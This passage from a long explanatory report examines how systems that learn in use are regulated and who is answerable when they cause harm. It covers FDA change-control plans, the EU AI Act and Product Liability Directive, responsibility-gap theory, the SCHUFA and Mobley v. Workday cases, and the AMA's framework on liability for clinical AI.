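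The written reasons for overrides could help separate faults in the tool from bias among officers. ICE acknowledged from the start that the tool left out relevant facts, including threats to national security, the length of a person's lawful residence and conditions in their home country. When an officer cites one of these facts, the override identifies information the tool lacks, but an officer who cites only the office's usual practice gives no reason to think the score is wrong. The timing of overrides could also help, because a sudden rise can't come from a new fault in the tool if the scoring and the mix of cases have stayed the same.

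Immigration judges provide a second opinion. They have denied bond in about 54% of hearings since 2001, according to Evans and Koulish, so ICE could have checked whether judges granted bond more often to people whom supervisors had detained despite low scores. But detainees have to request these hearings, and many have no lawyer to help them, so the cases judges see are not typical. Judges can also share officers' biases.

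The most direct evidence would be what people do after release, although ICE cannot observe this for anyone it keeps in custody. ICE could have started with the 1,558 people the tool recommended releasing in its first 17 months, of whom supervisors released 1,039. If hardly any of those released absconded or committed crimes, the tool was probably right about people like them. Supervisors might still have been right to detain the other 519, because they may have picked out the riskier cases. The 267 who were allowed bond could provide a partial check, since some of them presumably paid it and were released.

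## Can a regulator approve a system that will change in use?

ICE changed the scoring in its detention tool and told its field offices in a memo. A company that sells medical software in the United States has less freedom to change its product. The FDA authorises a device based on evidence about one version, and the company generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

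An adaptive system fits this arrangement badly because it may give the same patient different advice a month after authorisation, and the evidence then describes a version that nobody uses. The FDA and the European Union both let a developer describe future changes when it first seeks approval, and that approval covers them too. This is a compromise between requiring systems to stay fixed, which would leave them out of date, and reviewing every new version, when few reviews would finish before the next monthly update.

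### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA accepted that its traditional rules did not suit software that adapts. The AI devices it had authorised were typically locked, meaning they did not adapt with use. A developer needed a new review for any software change that created a risk of significant harm, altered a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affected clinical performance. Retraining on new data would often meet one of these conditions, so a developer that retrained every month might have needed twelve reviews a year.

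The paper proposed change-control plans as a solution. The first plans appeared in 2020, well before the rules were settled, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. A developer does not need to apply again for a change that follows an authorised plan.

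The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) followed with detailed advice. It is guidance, so developers may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part plan.

The agency became more cautious over time. In 2019 it was willing to discuss plans to extend a device from adults to children, or from one type of cancer to another. By 2024 it had concluded that it could rarely judge such changes in advance, and that a plan should generally limit a device to the uses and patients it was authorised for.

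### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a version of the back-pain tool is made for emergency departments. It reads the record of an adult who has had an accident and warns the doctor if the patient may have a spinal injury that needs urgent surgery. The FDA would oversee this version because it supports urgent decisions. In the tests that supported its authorisation, the tool caught 90% of these injuries (its sensitivity) and raised a false alarm for 30% of the other patients. The developer wants to retrain it every three months to reduce false alarms.

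The **description of modifications** lists what may change. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the developer can test. The only change in this plan is retraining on more patients of the same kind, with the same inputs, to lower the false alarm rate while keeping sensitivity within 2 percentage points of the original 90%. The developer also has to state how often it expects to update the tool, whether people or software will put the updates into use, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If each hospital's copy will learn from that hospital's patients, the developer has to explain which local conditions justify that.

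The **modification protocol** covers how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The main issue with the data is the reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer in each case. Here a panel of spinal surgeons reviews each patient's scans and progress six weeks later, without seeing what the tool advised. The test cases have to stay separate from the training cases and should generally come from other hospitals.

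The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version. If the developer compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points each time, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates without any version failing its test. With the same allowance, a comparison with the original would fail any version below 88%.

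Showing that a version has stayed above 88% takes a lot of data. Suppose the test set includes 400 patients with spinal injuries and the retrained tool catches 356 of them, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 92%, so the developer can't rule out that the true rate is below 88%. Ruling that out at the same 89% rate would take about 3,800 injured patients. A developer who retrains every three months may not be able to collect that many new test cases in time, and reusing the old ones makes it more likely that a version passes by chance.

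If a new version misses its targets, the developer has to record the failure and withhold the update. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If the version passes, the developer updates the instructions, tells users what has changed and monitors the tool in use.

The **impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary transfers to a surgical unit. The main risk is missed injuries, which could be concentrated in a small group. If 5% of injured patients need an interpreter, sensitivity for them could fall from 90% to 60% while overall sensitivity dropped by only 1.5 points, within the limit. The developer therefore needs a separate target for that group and enough test patients from it to check whether the target is met.

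| What the developer wants to do | What happens under the plan |
|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that meets every target | No new application |
| Release a retrained version that catches only 85% of injuries | The plan blocks the release |
| Retrain as planned, but use doctors' referral decisions as the reference standard | New application likely |
| Offer the tool for children | New application |

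The third row resembles one of the FDA's examples, in which a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one it had specified. The FDA would require a new application, even though the company's plan allowed the retraining. This rule matters for any system that learns from people, because a developer would need a new application to replace a panel's considered answers with the decisions busy doctors made.

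In another example, a company retrains an alarm for intensive-care patients and finds that the alarm can now predict a crisis. The company can't advertise the new ability without applying again, because its plan included no method for testing predictions.

After authorisation, the developer runs these tests itself and keeps the records. The FDA relies on the developer to follow the approved procedure. If the developer departed from the plan, the device would generally become illegal to sell, and the FDA could seek to have it seized.

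### Updates that nobody reviews first

The FDA's guidance also covers software that updates itself, which the agency calls continuous learning. The FDA will consider plans for such software but recommends "boundaries or guardrails" on what an automatic update can do. Paulsen (2024) told the agency's advisers in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* that the FDA would probably look at how specific the changes can be, how the developer will monitor performance at different sites, and how users will learn about automatic changes.

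Some guardrails are much easier to check than others. Suppose the back-pain tool may automatically adjust only the level of predicted risk at which it issues a warning, and only between 10% and 20%. The developer can test both ends of that range before release. Raising the level can only reduce the number of warnings, so on the same patients every setting in the range will give results between those at 10% and 20%. If the tool may instead rewrite all the parameters of a large model, the developer has no such range to test. The plan then depends on an automatic test that every update must pass, and on that test including the right patients.

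### How many devices have plans

Few developers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Dabek and colleagues, who found 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a change-control plan. About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

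Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some developers may not want to retrain a product that already sells well, and so would have no use for a plan.

A device can also have a plan without learning continuously. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has a locked model that its developer updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

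Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and that devices on the market are still generally locked. The published count of plans does not separate automatic updates from manual ones, so we can't tell from it whether there are exceptions. Still, a hospital's authorised AI is almost certainly not learning from its patients every day.

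### Software that needs no plan

Much decision-support software never reaches the FDA. Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the agency revised its interpretation of the exclusion in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. To be excluded, software must work with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also leave the decision to a health professional who can review the basis for each recommendation. Software for patients and their carers generally remains a device, according to a summary by the training organisation CITI Program.

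None of these conditions depends on whether the software learns, so the developer of the original back-pain tool, which is for chronic pain, could retrain it on doctors' referrals every month without a change-control plan. Retraining the emergency version could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, so it would generally require either a plan or a new application. The emergency version can do more harm in a single case, but the learning problems described in earlier sections, such as copied bias and feedback loops, are just as likely in the chronic-pain version, which nobody reviews.

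The requirement that a professional can review the basis for the advice gives some protection, if the developer keeps the explanations up to date. Suppose the explanation doctors receive in January lists leg weakness as the most important factor, but by June retraining has given more weight to how long the symptoms have lasted. A doctor who relies on the January explanation is no longer reviewing the real basis for the advice.

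### The EU's rules on continued learning

The "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act includes systems for hiring, university admissions and immigration, as well as many medical devices. Before selling such a system, a developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses outside regulated products, including hiring and admissions, the developer carries out this assessment itself.

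Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any such modification. It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the developer determined those changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles an American change-control plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act leaves open how precisely a developer must describe the changes.

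Article 15 addresses feedback loops, which the FDA's guidance does not treat as a separate subject. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool that learns from recruiters' reactions to its own rankings would clearly carry this risk.

The wording of Article 15 covers some feedback loops more clearly than others. When a hospital model correctly warns that a patient may die and staff save the patient, the warning is not biased, but training the next version on the patient's survival can still make it less accurate. A developer could argue that Article 15 does not cover this case. The wording also applies only to systems that continue to learn, so a fixed tool trained once on an earlier tool's output may not be covered, although the Act has separate rules on training data.

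Developers of medical devices cannot rely on the exception in Article 43 alone, because they must also satisfy the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU law yet provides an equivalent of the American procedure. An update that the AI Act permits may therefore still count as a significant change under device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of repeated assessments often leads companies to sell a fixed model instead. The reform would add change-control plans to device law.

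Developers have also been unsure about the timetable. The Act originally set the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Retesting military systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The main international rule for those systems is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed (*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*,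 2006).

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The testers must confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

Both documents are about weapons. The directive covers software that points out or prioritises targets as part of a weapon system, but it may not cover a separate program that helps staff officers compare plans or sort intelligence. It is also debatable whether such a program is a "means or method of warfare" under Article 36. As in American medicine, software that only advises may get less scrutiny than its influence warrants.

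Systems are hard to retest during a war. Suppose a program that identifies military vehicles in aerial images starts to fail because the enemy has changed its camouflage. The developer can retrain the program in a day, but a full evaluation takes three months. Until it is finished, commanders must use either the failing version or one that nobody has fully tested. A plan agreed in advance could help by setting a short series of tests that every retrained version must pass, and by requiring a return to the old version if the new one fails.

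Those tests need answers that are independent of the program. If analysts confirm most of what the program suggests, and the developer uses their confirmations both to train the next version and to test it, the program will score well even where it and the analysts are both wrong. A fairer test would use a sample of images that other analysts have judged without the program's help, or later evidence of what was actually there.

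### Should regulators watch results instead?

A change-control plan can include only the changes a developer foresees, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that developers of innovative systems often can't foresee future changes. These plans also don't address a system that gets less accurate while its software stays the same. EuroSCORE's risk estimates went out of date although its formula hadn't changed, so no rule about modifications would have prompted anyone to review it. On this view, regulators should focus more on how well the software is working now than on whether it has changed.

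Existing reporting systems are poorly suited to that job. The FDA collects reports of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions, so a hospital has nothing to report when a device gradually loses accuracy. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues studied 943 adverse event reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective.

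Generative AI strengthens the case for monitoring because a medical assistant may rely on a general model that another company can update at any time. As of 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In August of that year, the agency used its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* to request views on how it should regulate them.

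Among other ideas, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists possible forms of monitoring, including repeated standard tests and clinicians' reviews of a sample of outputs. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, adds that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper is not a policy, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to carry out these ideas.

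The best argument for planned limits is that monitoring detects harm only after patients have suffered it, and often slowly. Suppose an emergency department sees 20 patients a month with serious spinal injuries, and an update cuts the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Missed injuries rise from an average of two a month to four. But even at 90% sensitivity, the tool would miss four or more in about 13% of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. A test before release, on several thousand patients from many hospitals, would have revealed the drop before it affected anyone.

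Monitoring also needs a set limit on how far accuracy can fall before action is required. A developer that sets this limit after seeing the results has an incentive to make it lenient. If the limit is recorded beforehand, an outsider can check whether the developer kept to it. Monitoring accuracy alone, however closely, can still miss a self-fulfilling prediction, like the one that led the clinic to withhold surgery from older patients.

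These arguments support using both methods, and Afdideh and colleagues built a system that uses both. Their software makes separate decisions about each newly trained model and the model already in use. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software rejected any new version with a sensitivity below 65%. It sent a version to clinicians for review if its sensitivity was below 66% or more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3%. It also raised an alarm if the model in use was failing on the latest patients.

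The limits caught a small decline, when a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% went to clinicians, and a large one, when the researchers deliberately corrupted 25,000 training cases and sensitivity fell to 42.8%. In a separate test on real data, the software detected the difference between patients at two hospitals every time with batches of 500 or more, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital. However, it looks only for changes in the patients' recorded features. It would miss a change in what those features mean, such as a new treatment that makes the same symptoms less dangerous. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative.

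The two checks can conflict. When the researchers fed in 100 cases with extremely distorted measurements, the model in use failed on them and set off the alarm. The software still approved the new version, even though its sensitivity of 69.7% was lower than that of the version the software had just sent for review. Afdideh and colleagues see such an alarm as a reason to release the new version sooner. But the software had tested the new version on the original, fixed set of patients, and only 100 of that version's 20,994 training cases came from the distorted batch, so it would probably have failed on those cases too. A plan that lets an alarm speed up an update should therefore require the developer to test the update on the cases that caused the alarm.

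## Who is answerable for a system that its users helped to train?

A developer can follow an approved change-control plan exactly and still release an update that harms somebody. If the update learned from users' decisions, the developer can say that the users taught the system, and the users can reply that they did not design it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anybody deserves blame in such a case, while courts and legislators have started to decide who must explain the harm, correct it or pay for it.

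### The dispute about a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the widely accepted view that people are responsible for what happens only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the machine's behaviour follows from its design. The behaviour of a machine that learns in use also depends on experience that its maker never saw. Matthias is especially concerned about systems that learn by trial and error while they work, because they have no separate training period and their mistakes are part of how they learn.

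Matthias concluded that if neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do, it is unjust to hold either of them responsible. Society must then either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

The back-pain tool that retrains every month seems to fit his description. In January the developer can't know what the April model will recommend for a particular patient, because that depends on referrals the doctors haven't made yet. But the developer can foresee that a model trained on referrals will copy any unfairness in them. The developer also chose the label, the retraining schedule and the tests, and can stop an update. Some harm would still be hard to foresee, for instance if a temporary doctor recorded dozens of referrals under the wrong code and the tests missed the error.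 The gap is therefore real, but much narrower than it would be if the developer could foresee nothing about the model's output.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that any such gap exists. In his view, responsibility covers several practices: asking people for their reasons, judging what an action reveals about someone's values, and imposing blame or penalties. Not all of these depend on the kind of control that Matthias had in mind. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to cover new technology and, in some respects, even the machines themselves.

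A patient could ask the clinic's medical director why the clinic let a model learn from referrals that nobody had checked. The question is fair even if the director could not have predicted the patient's score. Tigard is right that somebody can nearly always be asked. However, a director who doesn't know what changed between the March and April models can't explain the mistake or promise that it won't happen again.

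Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) take a position between these two in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers several problems. The clinic could have any one of these problems or all of them at once.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anybody who deserves blame | The doctors referred in good faith and the developer followed its plan |
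| Moral accountability | Anybody who can explain an action to the people it affected | The doctor can't say why the score was low |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public body | A publicly funded clinic can't tell an inspector which version it used |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and act on it | The doctors don't know that their referrals train the tool |

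Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that responsibility gaps have legal and organisational causes as well as learning, so a system that does not learn can have them too. ICE, for instance, changed its detention tool's scoring by memo. The rules were written down and entirely predictable to the officials who edited them, but outsiders needed a lawsuit to find out what they were.

One remedy is rarely enough. An injured patient can receive compensation from an insurer without learning what went wrong, and explaining the injury doesn't prevent the next one. The clinic could begin to close the gap in the last row this week by telling its doctors that they are training the tool.

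*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) similarly distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight in medicine. Agyei describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, with Watson for Oncology among the examples. The term means that organisations often fail to assign the duties clearly or to carry them out, not that no law applies.

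### Many contributors and the nearest human

Long before systems learned from their users, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computing makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. One obstacle is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that no single person seems responsible for a failure. Another is that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

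When a tool is retrained on its users' decisions, many more people shape its advice. Suppose 20 doctors at a clinic see the same number of patients, and each refers 30 in 100 patients who need an interpreter, compared with 60 in 100 similar patients who speak fluent English. The tool learns a score of 0.30 for patients who need an interpreter, and it recommends referral only above 0.5. If one doctor had treated both groups alike, the score would have been 0.315 and the recommendation would have been the same. At least 14 of the 20 would have had to treat both groups alike to push the score above 0.5. Each doctor can therefore truthfully say that the tool would have given the same advice without their own bias.

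The designer, acting alone, might have prevented or exposed the result by choosing "recovered" as the label, or by requiring the developer to compare the two groups before every release. Nissenbaum recommended clear standards of care for software, and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defect even if nobody proves carelessness. Strict liability avoids the problem of many hands because the injured person doesn't have to identify who caused the defect.

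Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described the opposite failure, in which people blame one person too readily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the companies behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the automated systems had limited what they understood and could do.

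*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection regulator, describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for invented psychiatric patients. When the system's recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had no recommendation. A doctor whom a hospital presents as the safeguard against the system's errors may therefore make worse decisions when the system is wrong than a doctor working without it.

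Unlike Elish's operators, who had not trained the machines that failed, the clinic's doctors supplied the pattern that the tool learned. This doesn't make the doctor using the tool responsible for its advice. A doctor who referred too few patients last year is answerable for those decisions to the patients they affected. The developer, with the clinic's agreement, turned those decisions into advice for everybody else.

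### What each role controls and can find out

Duties are easier to assign once it is clear what each party can do. The trainer's row in the table covers both paid raters and people whose ordinary decisions become labels.

| Role | Controls | Can know | Can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | What the model predicts, its inputs and its label | Whether the label matches the real aim | The design, before training or at a redesign |
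| Trainer or rater | Their own ratings or decisions | Why they judged a case as they did, but rarely how the developer used it | Their later judgements, but not a model that has already learned from them |
| Developer | Selection of training data, tests, releases and version records | How versions differ, but not what happened to patients unless the deployer reports it | The model, by retraining it, withdrawing it or restoring an old version |
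| Deployer | Whether to use the system, its local settings, and staff time and training | Outcomes, overrides and differences between groups at its own site | Settings and working practice; it can also suspend the system and contact people affected |
| Individual user | The decision in one case | Facts about the person that the record leaves out | That decision; the user can also report a suspected fault |

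The designer usually works for the developer, which has the old models. The clinic has the patients' outcomes, so neither organisation can investigate a pattern of bad advice without the other. Unless their contract requires them to share this information, each can truthfully say it did not see the problem.

### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

EU data-protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

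SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with groups of similar people whose past behaviour it knows. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but said the weights it gave different factors were a trade secret. It also said its customers made the decisions.

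The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the lender counted as the decision-maker, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have the information needed to give one. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works.

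The judgment locates the automated decision in the calculation of the score, one step before bank employees became involved. Barot instead summarises the case as a finding that the employees' involvement was not meaningful. The judgment matters for decision-support systems because it means a company can't escape the rule merely by leaving the last step to a person at another organisation.

The ruling also makes a system's legal position depend on its users' habits. Suppose recruiters depart from a vendor's ranking in a third of cases at first, but in only 1% a year later. They now draw on it far more strongly, though the software may not have changed.

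A hiring vendor may still be in a different position from SCHUFA, which was a controller under data-protection law because it decided for itself how and why to process people's data. A vendor that handles applicants' data only on an employer's instructions is a processor, and the duty to explain remains with the employer. However, a vendor that reuses recruiters' decisions to improve a product it sells to other employers will find it hard to argue that it is only following instructions.

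In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. If a system retrains every month, the explanation presumably has to describe the version that processed the person's data.

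### When a deployer becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act gives the provider most of the duties for a high-risk system. The provider must manage risks, check the training data for bias, write instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system's performance. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and suspend use.

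The Act is poorly suited to a system that learns from the deployer's staff. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that "input data" is relevant and representative, as far as they control it. Input data is the information from which the system produces an output, such as an applicant's CV. If the developer uses a recruiter's rejection of that applicant as a label, the rejection becomes training data, which Article 10 makes the provider's responsibility. An employer therefore has a duty to give the system suitable CVs, but no matching duty to ensure that its recruiters' decisions are good examples for it to learn from.

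Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A university that buys a general AI assistant and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants could therefore become a provider. The original provider then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

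Whether retraining shifts responsibility depends largely on what the provider's original assessment covered. Suppose two employers retrain the same hiring tool on their own recruiters' decisions, and both versions learn the same bias. The first employer uses a retraining function that the provider planned for and included in the assessment. This isn't a substantial modification, so the provider keeps its duties. The second employer exports the model and retrains it by a method that the provider never assessed. If this affects the tool's compliance with the Act, that employer becomes the provider.

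Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, such as rejected job and university applicants, the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

### Paying for harm from a product that learned

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It explicitly treats software as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date.

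Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason not to hold the manufacturer responsible, but under the directive it is a risk that the manufacturer accepted.

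A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Under the directive, control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorised, and the continuing ability to supply updates. The developer of the back-pain tool could therefore hardly argue that the tool was sound on delivery and that the doctors made it defective later. An organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, takes the manufacturer's place.

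The new rules may later apply even to a product sold before the deadline. According to the introductory text, a product that continuous learning has substantially modified should count as newly placed on the market when the modification happens.

Patients will still have to show that a tool was defective, and one wrong recommendation is not enough, because a tool that catches 90% of serious injuries misses one in ten even when it works as promised. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Unless national law excludes this defence, a manufacturer may escape liability if scientific knowledge at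 the time could not have revealed the defect.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Discrimination or lost earnings alone do not trigger liability, so job applicants who suffer only these harms have no claim under it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed companion law on fault-based claims involving AI, so applicants must rely on discrimination law, data-protection law and national rules on fault.

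### Mobley v. Workday

A discrimination case in the United States is testing how far a vendor is answerable for its hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers using screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company, and that all of them rejected him. He and three other named applicants claim discrimination based on age, race and disability, and a claim of sex discrimination was added in 2026. They have not yet proved any of these claims.

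*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), an account by a New Zealand consultancy, explains how Workday's hiring tools work. One compares the skills in a job posting with those in an applicant's CV and shows the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Others come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case because the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent, although it rejected their separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. The court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, which takes no part in deciding whom to hire even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everybody over 40. The applicants alleged that Workday's tools recommended some people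 and rejected others, which is traditionally part of an employer's job. The judge wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. It covers only people whose applications went through AI features that the employer had switched on. Strydom points out that this excludes anyone screened solely on criteria the employer chose, because Workday's role is then again like that of a spreadsheet maker.

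A tool that learns from recruiters falls between these two categories. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the applicants argue HiredScore's features reflect past hiring patterns that disadvantaged older people. Suppose an employer never set an age limit, but its recruiters had rejected most older applicants and a vendor's model learned to do the same. Neither the employer nor the vendor would have specified age as a criterion. The court has put off deciding whether any difference in results comes from employers' preferences or from Workday's own algorithms. If a tool is trained on employers' preferences, the difference may well come from both.

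The court has mostly sided with Workday in the dispute over evidence. In May 2026 it refused to make the company hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled it. The court then reconsidered whether Workday possessed the data, which is on Workday's servers, and decided in July that it did not. Employers keep the data in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of the skills-matching tool are privileged, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom concludes that an employer can't rely on the vendor's tests to defend its own decisions.

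*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge in the Workday case refused to dismiss the discrimination claims in June 2026. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Workday claimed that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" at a hearing. On 10 November Workday opposed the applicants' attempt to bring a full class action. Mills reports that it also asked the court to break up the age collective, which has more than 15,000 members. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

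An employer remains answerable even when the vendor is answerable too. Mills notes that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 explicitly rules out the use of an automated hiring tool as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Doctors, hospitals and vendors

On Thursday 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, published a framework (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives distinct duties to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The framework turns Elish's concern into policy. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by a tool when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

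The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such a clause makes one party to a contract cover the other's losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a fault in a model it can't inspect.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to answer for the resulting errors.

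Contracts can currently protect a developer from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and it owes that person the same amount even if another party contributed to the harm.

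The AMA favours rules that protect its members. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools, while the trade group for device makers opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The AMA's argument for protecting doctors is strongest where a doctor can't check the information the tool used, such as incomplete laboratory results. It is weaker where the doctor has examined the patient and found something that doesn't fit the tool's advice.

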